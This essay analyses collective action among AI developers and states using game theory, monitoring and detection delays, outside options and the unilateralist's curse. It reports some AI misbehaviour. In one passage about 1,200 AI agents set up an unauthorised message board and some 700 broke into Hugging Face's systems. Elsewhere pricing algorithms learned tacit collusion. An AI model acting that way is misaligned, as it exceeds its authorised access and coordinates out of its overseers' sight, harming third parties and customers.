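# Collective action among many actors who each hold powerful AI tools

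## The problem, the actors and the games

In a collective action problem, all the actors would gain if enough of them acted together, but each has a reason not to or cannot count on the others. Overfishing is the usual example. Every crew would earn more over the years if all caught less, but a crew that stays in port alone only leaves more fish for the rest. The Atlantic cod stock collapsed in this way by 1992. Economists and political scientists have mostly studied such problems among people, firms and states without powerful AI tools. AI raises an actor's capability, meaning what it can achieve alone with the AI tools it holds. An actor that can do more alone may see less reason to join with others. But the same tools can also help actors draft terms, compare offers and watch for cheating, which may make joining easier. Which effect is stronger depends a good deal on the kind of problem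 the actors face.

### Developers who would slow down together

In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, whether he would argue for a pause in building larger models if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. He replied, "I think so" (New Savanna, *Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. The next month, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the competitive pressure that keeps any one company or country from slowing down first.

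Suppose five developers lead the field in AI. Each can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible, or pace, which means holding development back so that safety work can keep up. All five would rather pace together than race together. Pacing gives developers time to find out how new models fail, and the added safety protects everyone, including a developer that never slowed down. That makes it a public good, a benefit that everyone in a group receives whether or not they contributed to it. A developer that keeps racing while the other four pace is free riding, which means benefiting from a public good without contributing to it. It also has another incentive to keep racing, since, as Anthropic remarked, whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead.

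The leading AI startups could in theory slow down at any time, as Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. But if all five are racing, and any one that slowed down alone would only fall behind, then they are in an equilibrium, which means no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, starts from the fact that agents who each act rationally in their own interest can together produce a result none of them wants.

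### Group size

David Hume described the problem of collective action in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the work will fail unless he does his part. A thousand neighbours cannot agree to do the same, because the job is hard to organise among so many and each looks for an excuse to leave the expense to the rest.

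In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that larger groups provide less of a shared good, because each member's part of the benefit shrinks while the cost of organising grows. Many scholars at the time assumed that people with a common interest would act on it. For example, a security tool that every firm in an industry can use once it exists might cost 20 to build and be worth 100 to the industry, split equally. With four firms, each gains 25, so any one of them would profit even if it paid the full cost. With ten firms, each gains 10, so no firm will pay 20 for the tool, and it goes unbuilt although the industry would be 80 better off with it.

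Olson made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which one member gains enough to pay for the good alone. If one of the ten firms is large enough to receive 30 of the 100 in benefits, it builds the tool for 20 and nets 10, and the other nine benefit without paying. The group may still get too little of the good. If an improved version would cost another 20 and add 60 in benefits across the industry, the large firm's 30 per cent share would be only 18, so it would not pay for the improvement. Where no member gains enough to pay alone, Olson looked to selective incentives, which reward only those who contribute or penalise only those who don't.

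Each member's share shrinks as the group grows only if members divide a fixed benefit, which is true of some goods but not others. A published method for catching deception in AI models may be worth as much to the tenth laboratory that adopts it as to the first. Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver, in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), objected that with many public goods, a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom contributing is worthwhile. Olson's point that larger groups are harder to organise survives that objection. Frontier AI developers are few, so on his account they should be easier to organise than a large group, but even two players can fail to cooperate.

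### Four games

Game theory reduces a situation to players, options and payoffs. In the tables below, A and B are two developers, and each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers are illustrative.

The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story in which the police question two suspects separately and offer each leniency for testifying against the other.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
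| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B paces, A gets 5 by racing instead of 3 by pacing, and if B races, A gets 1 instead of 0. B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. The obstacle is the temptation to race, which trust does not remove, because A would race even if B were certain to pace.

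In the *stag hunt*, hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither developer wants to race if the other paces, since A gets 4 when both pace and only 3 when it races past B. Both developers pacing is an equilibrium, but so is both racing, because a developer that paces alone gets 0 instead of 2. Mistrust blocks agreement, and the payoffs in the table determine how much trust A needs before it will pace. If A believes that B will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* to A and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A paces only if *p* exceeds two thirds.

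Extra players make that harder. Suppose the payoffs stay the same, a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown, and each rival keeps its word with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pace is 0.9³, or about 0.73, so A joins. A fourth rival lowers the chance to 0.656, just under two thirds, so A races and the slowdown fails, even though all five developers want the same outcome.

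*Chicken* is the game of two drivers who head straight for each other, where the one who swerves loses face.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| A races | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

Each developer again does best by racing while its rival paces, but now a joint race is the worst outcome for both. If A is sure that B will race, A yields and gets a payoff of 1. Each side therefore has a reason to engage in brinkmanship, appearing certain to race so that the other yields, and sometimes neither does. In one equilibrium of this table, each developer races with probability one quarter, so both race one time in sixteen.

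In a *pure coordination* game, the players only have to make the same choice. Suppose A and B are choosing between two formats, X and Y, for reporting AI accidents.

| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| A picks X | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A picks Y | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

When nobody gains by cheating, the only difficulty is choosing among good outcomes, and a public announcement may settle the choice. Choosing is harder if actor A slightly prefers outcome X and actor B prefers Y, because they then have something to bargain over. The literature review *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) mainly distinguishes situations in which individual and collective interests diverge, as in the prisoner's dilemma, from those in which they converge, as when developers settle on common platforms. It finds that collective action is generally easier when interests converge.

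An agreement to slow down would also require some coordination, even among developers who trusted one another. Someone has to decide what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. On 30 November 2026, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next one. The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with proof of safeguards before each threshold. A developer could be willing to accept either rule and still see no agreement because the developers had not settled on one.

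Which game developers are playing when they decide whether to race depends on when racing is the better choice. If a developer does better by racing than by pacing whatever its rival does, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing is better only when the rival races, it is a stag hunt. If racing is better only when the rival paces, it is chicken.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the common name for the situation. Yet a developer that sincerely intends to slow down whenever its rivals verifiably do so is in a stag hunt. Good inspection may be enough in a stag hunt, whereas a prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating. Anthropic's essay has elements of both games, since it offers to pause along with the others but also calls the incentive to defect quietly "enormous".

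Anthropic's June offer is weak evidence of its payoffs, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma loses nothing by promising to stop once everyone else has. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical Tech Trenches blog post, dismisses the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept". That is too quick a judgement of motive, since a sincere developer would make the same promise, but it is a fair warning against inferring developers' payoffs from their promises.

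People also disagree about the second comparison. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that one official, speaking for the Trump administration's side, answered calls for a pause with "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The official assumes that racing against a racing rival is better than pacing alone. Someone who expects an uncontrolled race to end in catastrophe for both sides would disagree, and would see a game of chicken. Much of the disagreement over which game this is therefore comes from disagreement over how dangerous the technology is.

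### How separate efforts combine

Economists long treated the amount of a public good as the sum of what individuals contribute. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer proposed two other rules. He imagined an island where each citizen builds the dike along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so the weakest effort determines everyone's protection. In his opposite case, anti-missile batteries around a city fire at one incoming missile, and only the best shot counts because a single hit saves the city.

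| Rule | Result if three developers put in 2, 5 and 9 | Whose small extra effort helps | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | Anyone's | Load on shared software infrastructure |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only the lowest contributor's | Safeguards against misuse |
| Best shot | 9 | Only the highest contributor's | Finding a flaw in common software |

Code hosting shows how many users' activity can add up to a strain on a shared service. GitHub, the site where programmers build most of the world's software, received roughly one billion commits (recorded changes to code) in 2025. Anthropic reports that by mid-2026 GitHub was receiving 275 million a week, as AI agents wrote more of the code, and was struggling to add capacity. No single user causes that strain, so one user who cut back would barely relieve it.

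Safeguards against misuse are closer to a weakest-link problem. An attacker who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the capable model with the poorest protections, and safeguards on other models then do little to stop the attack. For this reason, safety advocates worry about systems that users can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Axios contrasted this concern with the complaint that Amodei's proposed rules would burden small models.

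The search for security flaws follows the best-shot rule, since one finder per flaw is enough. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved to patching, which follows a different rule because an intruder may need only one unpatched machine on a network.

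These rules produce the games of the previous pages. Suppose two developers each decide whether to supply one unit of effort, and a developer that does so lowers its own payoff by 3. If efforts add up and every unit gives 2 to both developers, a unit creates 4 in total but returns only 2 to its supplier, so neither supplies it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If each receives 5 only when both contribute, each will contribute as long as it trusts the other to do so, which is a stag hunt. If one unit is enough to give each of them 5, each would prefer that the other supply it, much as in chicken.

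Hirshleifer concluded that the shortfall is smaller under the weakest-link rule than under addition, and larger under the best-shot rule. A citizen who neglects his stretch of dike floods himself along with his neighbours, whereas the owner of the second-best battery can rely on the best one. The finding about the weakest-link rule assumes that the islanders want roughly the same protection. Under that rule, a developer who cares little about a danger sets a low level of protection for everyone.

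### Individuals, firms and states

Individuals number in the billions, so the difficulties Olson described in organizing large groups are greatest among them. Few can train a frontier model, but many can use one, for good or harm. Individuals are subject to courts and police, so a rule can bind them without unanimous consent, but someone must be able to detect whoever breaks it.

Only a few firms build the strongest AI systems, and each can decide alone when to train and when to release them. AI also lets a firm do more with the same staff. Anthropic claims that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of one of 1,000. Anthropic sells these tools and offers no measurement for that ratio, so the claim is better read as indicating the direction of the change than its size.

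Firms can sign contracts that a court will enforce, but competition rules restrict what rivals may agree among themselves. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver for this reason, and that European firms have no equivalent authority to ask. A government can go further and impose a limit on all firms. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued in June that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, warns in a remark quoted by Axios that the rules Amodei proposes carry fixed costs that large companies can absorb but startups cannot.

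There are fewer than two hundred states, and only a few host leading AI developers. Unlike firms, states can pass laws, close data centres, restrict exports and use force. But no higher court or government can compel them, so a treaty between them has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each member prefers to keep.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a plan in September that closely follows these differences. A single company can decide on its own to admit outside evaluators, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries have to act together to set common limits, in some cases with government support. Limits that also cover authoritarian countries require states to negotiate and then verify compliance.

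The number of actors that hold strong AI is harder to pin down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) refers to "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". The same November essay, as reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, roughly estimates that the leading US developers are usually at most a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months. This is one competitor's estimate, not an independent count. If it is about right, a leading US developer that stops for half a year can expect at least one American rival to pass it, and China can be expected to catch up if the United States as a whole stops for a year.

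Those gaps are between AI developers, who are far outnumbered by users. In July, Axios wrote that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were closing the gap and putting advanced capabilities beyond the control of any single company or government. An agreement among the leading developers could govern what they train next, but it would not recover the copies that others have already downloaded.

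## What greater capability does to the chance of an agreement

The games described so far lasted a single round, and their payoffs never changed. Real developers and states deal with one another for years, and each generation of AI changes what they stand to gain and lose. Stronger AI can make breaking an agreement more profitable, but it can also make an uncontrolled race more dangerous. It can increase both what one actor achieves alone and what several achieve together. So there is no general theoretical answer to whether greater capability helps or hurts agreement, but theorists can identify the quantities that matter and work out how far each has to change before an agreement fails.

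### Keeping an agreement when the game repeats

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, two developers each choose whether to race or pace. A developer gets T if it races while its rival paces, R if both pace, and P if both race. In a single round, a developer always does better by racing. Over many rounds, a developer that races in one round may lose its rival's cooperation in later rounds. The simplest strategy built on that threat is *grim trigger*, in which a developer paces until its rival races, then races forever.

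Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how much the developer cares about later rounds. The discount factor *d*, a number between 0 and 1, measures this. A payoff of 1 in the next round is worth *d* now. The discount factor can also be the probability of a next round, as in *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023).

A developer that keeps pacing gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − *d*) in total. A developer that cheats gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + *d*P/(1 − *d*). Pacing is worth at least as much as cheating when

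*d* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The numerator is the one-round gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus R − P, the loss in each later round after cooperation breaks down.

In the earlier table T was 5, R was 3 and P was 1, so the bound is 2/4, or 0.5. If stronger AI makes a solo lead more valuable and T rises to 7, the bound becomes 4/6, or about 0.67, and two developers with a discount factor of 0.6 break an agreement they would have kept before. But if the same AI also makes a joint race dangerous, so that P falls to −3, the bound drops to 4/10, or 0.4, and the agreement is easier to keep than at the start. This is because the gain from cheating doubled, from 2 to 4, while the loss in each later round tripled, from 2 to 6.

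That last step also depends on the payoff for pacing while the rival races, which isn't in the formula. It was 0 in the earlier table. If it stays at 0 while P falls to −3, a developer facing a racer does better to give way. The game is then chicken, and the threat to race forever is hard to believe, because carrying it out would leave the developer 3 worse off each round than pacing. The figure of 0.4 holds only if the payoff for pacing against a racer falls too, say to −4. That could happen if one reckless developer is enough to endanger everyone, since a developer would then get no protection from pacing while its rival races.

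Capability can also change *d*. Suppose two developers value next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's, and both see a 30 per cent chance that one of them wins the race for good within the year. Their discount factor is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. With P still at 1, that is high enough to keep the agreement when T is 5 but not when T is 7.

Each developer also has to guess how patient the other is. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) shows that a patient player may still defect if it thinks its opponent is probably impatient. With the original payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, pacing in the first round is worth 7.5 against a patient rival that plays grim trigger and 1.5 against an impatient one that races at once. Racing is worth 6.5 against the patient rival and 2.5 against the impatient one. So a developer patient enough to cooperate will race if it thinks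 its rival is more likely than not to be impatient. A company that expects decisive AI in two years has a lower discount factor than one that expects it in twenty, and its rivals may not know which it expects.

Two patient developers can end up racing even if each believes the other is patient. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), a study of people playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI partner, notes that mutual defection is always an equilibrium of that game. The bound therefore shows only when an agreement can last, not whether the developers will reach one.

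### Cheating that goes unnoticed

So far the rival has noticed a cheat straight away. Suppose instead that it takes *k* rounds to notice and respond. The cheat now collects T for *k* rounds before its payoff drops to P, and the condition becomes

*d*ᵏ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

When *k* is 1, the rival responds in the next round and the condition is the same as before. Each extra round of delay multiplies the left side by *d* again, which makes it smaller. The table shows the longest delay at which an agreement can hold when *d* is 0.9 and R is 3.

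| Payoffs | Bound | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| T = 5, P = 1 | 0.5 | 6 rounds |
| T = 7, P = 1 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| T = 7, P = −3 | 0.4 | 8 rounds |

Patient developers can tolerate a long delay, but a larger reward for cheating halves the delay they can tolerate.

*Cooperation Under Network-Constrained Communication* (2025) finds a similar effect. In its model, two players play a prisoner's dilemma at each of a fixed number of locations, and news of cheating takes time to travel between locations. A longer delay leaves fewer games in which to punish the cheat. When the delay approaches the number of locations, cooperation becomes hard or impossible.

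*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) applies the idea to two countries that agree to hold back AI development. If one secretly goes ahead, the other has a window, *w*, in which to catch it. The chance of catching it is 1 − e⁻ᵐʷ, where *m* is the intensity of monitoring. To deter cheating, *m* has to be at least ξ/*w*, where ξ measures how tempting cheating is compared with cooperation. If AI progress halves the time a secret project needs, it halves *w*, and monitoring has to be twice as intense to deter cheating.

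Even a low chance of detection can deter cheating. In the paper's worked example, a chance of about 32 per cent is enough to make cheating worth no more than cooperating. But this deters only a country that weighs the odds in the same way. One that cheats anyway, out of recklessness or miscalculation, goes undetected 68 per cent of the time. To cut that to 10 per cent, governments would need about six times as much monitoring.

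### What each actor could get without a deal

An actor's outside option is what it can secure for itself if the parties reach no agreement. No actor will knowingly sign for less, so a deal that needs everyone's consent is possible only if its total value to the parties is at least the sum of their outside options.

If ten actors can produce 100 together and each can get 8 alone, their outside options add up to 80, leaving a surplus of 20 to divide. If AI then lets each get 11 alone, the outside options add up to 110, and no division of 100 will satisfy everybody. But if AI also raises the joint value to 150, the surplus is 40 and a deal is possible again. Being able to do more alone hurts the chance of a deal only when it outpaces what the group can do together. If AI had doubled every number, from 80 and 100 to 160 and 200, the surplus would have doubled to 40.

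An agreement with equal shares can fail even when the average actor would gain from it. Suppose one leading developer can get 50 alone and nine others can get 5 each. The total is 95, so a deal worth 100 could benefit everyone, but the leader would reject an equal share of 10 because it needs at least 50. If the benefit can't be divided, as with public safety, the others may need to compensate the leader in another way, such as with money or market access.

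In the prisoner's dilemma, the outside-option condition holds because both developers get more from joint pacing than from a joint race. Their difficulty is keeping the deal. But a developer so far ahead that it would get 4 from a race and only 3 from joint pacing has no reason to sign, and catching cheats would not give it one.

Monitoring can help meet one condition while making the other harder to meet. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country pays for the monitoring and joins only if cooperation, after that cost, still beats the race. In the ten-actor example with outside options of 8, each actor gains 2 from an equal split. Inspections that cost 3 per actor would therefore prevent a deal, even if they caught every cheat. If AI could do the same inspections for 1 per actor, each would still gain 1 by joining.

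#### When part of the group can leave

A deal can also fail because some of the members would do better by leaving and cooperating among themselves. Game theorists say a division of the joint value is in the *core* if no subgroup can get more this way. This is a stricter test than the outside-option condition, which only compares the deal with what each actor would get alone.

In the earlier example, ten actors have a joint value of 100 and each has an outside option of 8. Suppose any four of them could produce 45 as a group. Under equal shares, four members receive 40 between them, so any four would leave. Adjusting the shares doesn't help, because the four members with the smallest shares can never receive more than 40 in total. The core is therefore empty, meaning that no division of the 100 would keep every group of four in the deal, even though every member would rather have the deal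 than be alone.

Whether an agreement holds depends heavily on which groups could do better by leaving. If only the four leading developers could produce 45 together, the group could pay them 45 out of its 100 and still have 55 for the other six, who need 48, so an unequal deal would hold. If any four members could produce 45, every way of dividing the 100 would give some group of four a reason to leave. More capable AI could make an agreement more or less stable. If it raises the joint value to 150, equal shares give any four members 60, well above the 45 they could make by leaving. But if it also raises what any four can make on their own to 65, the deal is unstable again.

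How much a breakaway group can secure for itself depends on how the other developers behave. If four of ten developers left a deal and shared chips or research tools among themselves, they could keep most of the benefit. But they might gain very little by leaving to slow down together while the other six raced, so the threat to leave is probably weaker in a deal about slowing down.

### Doing tasks well and working together well

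The ten-actor example used invented amounts for how much AI raises the value of acting alone and of acting together. A model of how firms form suggests that different kinds of progress would affect these two values differently. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, separates an agent's competence from its coordination. Competence is skill at tasks such as coding and writing. Coordination is the ability to work with others without losing information or pulling in different directions.

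In their illustrative economy, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers is

*L* × exp(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)ᶜ ÷ (1 + *m*)

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *c* is its average coordination. The exponential term is the gain from dividing up the work, which is large at first and then levels off. Workers also build on what their colleagues produce, and they do this better when *c* is high. Dividing by 1 + *m* accounts for the attention they lose as the number of colleagues grows.

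Output per worker peaks at a firm size of 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1, where *c* is coordination. For coders and writers, whose coordination the paper sets at 0.75, the best size is six. The formula doesn't include competence, *L*, so doubling everyone's competence would double output but leave the best size at six. Raising *c* to 0.9 would increase the best size to between 16 and 17. As *c* approaches 1, the best size grows without limit, and above 1 a larger firm always produces more per worker than a smaller one.

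The paper's example of twelve coders shows how this affects the outside-option condition. Split into two firms of six, they produce 59.5 in total. Merged into one firm of twelve, they produce 57.2, so they have no reason to merge. If AI doubled every coder's competence, they would still have no reason to merge, because both totals would double, to 119 and 114.4. If AI instead raised coordination from 0.75 to 0.9, the formula would give the merged firm about 5.5 per cent more than the two separate ones, so the coders would have a reason to merge.

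By this account, AI progress so far has been the less helpful kind. Imas and colleagues judge that current systems often beat human experts at bounded tasks but still coordinate poorly. They cite Ord's estimates that the output of a team of AI agents grows with team size raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team increases output by only 39 to 60 per cent. They note that these estimates leave out the time a larger team saves.

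The paper also cites an incident in July 2026, when about 1,200 AI agents in a cybersecurity test set up an unauthorised message board and some 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It lists this among the failures of AI teams, and the agents weren't doing their assigned work. But 700 agents joining one attack is also coordination, even though nobody had asked for it. The incident is therefore weak evidence that AI agents can't act together, and rather better evidence that they won't always serve the people in charge when they do.

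The model is limited as a guide to agreements between rivals, because competing developers and states don't share an employer, as a firm's members do, or a goal, as copies of one AI model can. AI that coordinated work very well inside each company might only make each one stronger, without helping the companies cooperate with each other.

Greater capability could also change how many companies there are to bargain with. Gains in competence can make firms smaller at first, and Imas and colleagues cite evidence that AI-native startups employ about 25 per cent fewer people than comparable firms. Once AI coordination passes 1 in their model, production in a very large market concentrates in one giant firm. Fewer parties would make a deal simpler to negotiate, but a firm that large might have an outside option nobody else could match. Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios from a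 model, not forecasts.

#### Whether AI will learn to cooperate as it improves

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that, at least under current methods, AI won't become cooperative just by becoming more capable. They treat cooperation as a property of an equilibrium among several actors, so a single system can't have it the way it can have skill at mathematics. Developers mostly train and test AI on data that don't react to it, but in use it meets people, institutions and other AI systems that do.

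In their opening example, three competing AI systems book restaurant tables on a Friday evening in 2027. Each learns to make phantom bookings to improve its own users' chances, and the restaurants' systems overbook in response. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, though every system has done what its designers asked.

Trivedi and colleagues call this the self-undermining property. The harder a system exploits a pattern in other actors' behaviour, the more reason those actors have to change it. Suppose an improved booking agent would win its users 3 more tables if everyone else carried on as before, but restaurants and rival agents react in ways that lose those users 5. The users end up 2 tables worse off, even though the agent has improved on every test. Trivedi and colleagues expect the problem to grow with capability, because a stronger system exploits patterns more deeply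 and so provokes sharper responses. They prove that this happens whenever the responses are harmful and strong enough to outweigh the direct gain. The proof doesn't establish how often responses are that strong, which is an empirical question.

The paper argues that even a very capable system may fail to predict how everyone will react, because wide deployment creates situations with no precedent in the data and people respond to being predicted. It also argues that competition may not weed out uncooperative systems. That would require repeated dealings between identifiable partners, with reputations at stake and time for punishment to work, but AI agents often deal anonymously, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind a shell company.

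That answer fits the repeated-game condition well, because a cheater nobody can identify keeps collecting T and never gets P. But it applies mainly to the mass of AI users, since the few companies and governments at the frontier know who their rivals are.

The paper's examples also include pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above the competitive level without explicit communication. The paper counts this as a bad equilibrium, which it is for customers, though for the sellers it is successful cooperation. Capable systems can evidently sustain an arrangement among themselves, and everyone else may want that arrangement to fail.

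### AI compared with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons

States have agreed on some limits for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, argues that AI is structurally harder to coordinate on than any of these, and rates it worse on all eight points of comparison. In the table below, the ratings are Dasdan's, and the last column shows where each point would enter the conditions worked out above.

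| Point | Earlier weapons | AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Military | Military and economic | Raises T and outside options |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Inseparable | Lowers R, since restraint gives up civilian benefits |
| Verification | Visible facilities or materials | Software, hard to observe | Lengthens the delay *k* |
| Reputation | Taboo or stigma | Prestige | Raises T |
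| Barriers to entry | Moderate to very high | Low | Adds actors |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | None | Lowers R |
| Time to respond | Decades | Years | Lowers *d* |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Both at once | Raises T |

The list is less decisive than it looks. The first and last rows make nearly the same point, that AI is useful in both war and business, and the row on separable uses overlaps with both. Barriers to entry are low for using AI or following the leaders, but only a few firms build the strongest systems. Still, most of the points seem to point in the right direction, and all of them make one of the two conditions harder to meet.

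Dasdan then scores AI and nine other problems on a "Tragedy Index", which combines five ratings on a scale from 10 for low to 10,000 for extreme. Transformative AI scores 3,981, while nuclear-age security, climate change and bank runs score 1,000 each. That is a factor of four, not the orders of magnitude described in the abstract. The ratings are Dasdan's own judgements, and the paper describes the tenfold step between them as somewhat arbitrary. With a twofold step, AI would rate as about one and a half times as hard as the other three.

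The paper's main empirical case is the war between Russia and Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. The war is a poor guide to rivals in peacetime because the two countries had little cooperation left to lose, so the threat of ending it could hardly restrain them.

#### The case that shared danger helps

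The comparison of weapons leaves out how bad a race would be for those who take part. Dasdan argues elsewhere in the paper that the risk of catastrophe from badly controlled AI falls on both winners and losers. This raises AI's score on the Tragedy Index because, Dasdan reasons, a larger collective loss makes failure worse without making coordination easier.

That is correct only for a single round, where a developer just compares T with R. In a repeated game, a lower P makes a breakdown a stronger deterrent and so lowers the bound, as it did from 0.67 to 0.4. The danger may also reduce T, since a developer that races alone can cause a catastrophe and suffer from it. If T falls from 7 to 4 while P is −3, the bound is only 1/7, or 0.14. If T falls below 3, a developer does better by pacing when its rival paces, and the developers are in a stag hunt.

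Shared danger also reduces outside options. No deal was possible when ten actors could get 11 each by going alone but only 100 in total by working together. If they all come to believe that the danger of going alone cuts 11 to 8, a deal becomes possible, even though the joint value is still 100. It is enough for four of them to believe this, because those four then need 32 in total and the six sceptics need 66. The sceptics get better terms, however, so an actor has some reason to sound less worried than it is.

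These results hold only if there are later rounds. If a developer that cheats for a year wins permanently, or destroys everything, no punishment follows and the value of P doesn't matter. Dasdan rates the stakes of AI as extreme partly because falling behind could be irreversible, but also argues that even a decisive lead may be temporary, because rivals can copy, steal or rediscover what the leader has. If leads are temporary, rivals will meet again, and the threat of ending cooperation can deter some cheating.

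#### The case that better monitoring helps

Dasdan accepts that cooperation could last if the actors could reliably observe one another or make credible commitments. This concession matters because one of the paper's five conditions for a lasting coordination failure is that nothing can enforce a deal, and under that assumption it is unsurprising that deals fail. The argument therefore depends on the factual claim that AI development is impossible to verify because developers can copy software instantly and conceal training runs.

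The claim is probably too strong. Training frontier models takes large clusters of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software, and Dasdan includes hardware tracking in the most feasible package of remedies. Dasdan expects tracking to become less effective over time, as more efficient methods let developers get the same results from fewer chips, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that reached frontier-level reasoning in early 2025 with far less training compute.

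That is a serious objection to any fixed limit on hardware, but imperfect monitoring can still deter cheating. In the worked example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a one-in-three chance of catching a secret project was enough, even though inspectors would miss most violations. As projects became quicker and easier to hide, inspectors would have to keep the chance of detection high enough to deter them, on terms the parties still accepted.

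Dasdan says that a verifiable voluntary pause of at least twelve months by the major AI developers would prove the framework wrong, as would a global cap on computing power that nobody evaded.

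## When one actor's choice decides for everyone

An agreement can survive occasional cheating if the damage is limited and the other parties can respond in later rounds, but some acts don't meet these conditions. One laboratory can let a dangerous pathogen escape, and one company can publish the weights of a powerful model, after which nobody can recall the copies. Safety from such acts is a weakest-link good, so an agreement among nearly everyone may achieve little if one actor stays outside it. The risk depends on how many actors could commit the act and how likely each of them is to do it.

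### Why numbers matter

Suppose *N* actors can each commit a harmful act, and each does so with probability *p*. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one acts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

| Number of actors | Risk if *p* is 1% | Risk if *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

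If each actor poses a 1 per cent risk, five actors together pose a risk of about 5 per cent and a hundred pose a risk of 63 per cent, although no individual has become more reckless. To bring the risk from a hundred actors down to 5 per cent, each would have to cut its own risk to about one in 2,000. The risk also accumulates over time, so if the 1 per cent is a yearly figure, the total risk from five actors reaches 63 per cent after twenty years.

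The formula assumes that the actors choose independently. Actors who live under the same laws, follow the same news or consult the same AI model will often choose alike. In the extreme case, a hundred actors all act or all refrain, and the risk is 1 per cent, the same as for one. With partial correlation, the risk falls between the extreme case and the independent one. If each actor's probability is 0.1 per cent in calm times and 1.9 per cent in a crisis, and the two are equally likely, the average is still 1 per cent but the risk from a hundred actors is 47 per cent.

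Correlation lowers the risk only when a single act is enough to cause a disaster. If a disaster requires at least ten of the hundred actors to act, its probability is below one in ten million when they act independently and one in a hundred when they always act together.

AI can raise *N* by putting a harmful act within reach of more people, and it may lower *p* through safeguards and better advice.

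### Well-meaning actors who misjudge

An actor can do great harm without being selfish or malicious. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each can take some initiative alone and judges its value with some error. If the true value is negative, most will see that and hold back, but the most optimistic member may overestimate it enough to go ahead, and so decide for the whole group.

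Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction has usually made the highest estimate of what the item is worth, and so may have paid too much. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also begins with the winner's curse. One historical case Bostrom and colleagues give is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so and hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

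Suppose an act has a true value of −1, and each actor's estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead if its error is larger than +1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 per cent.

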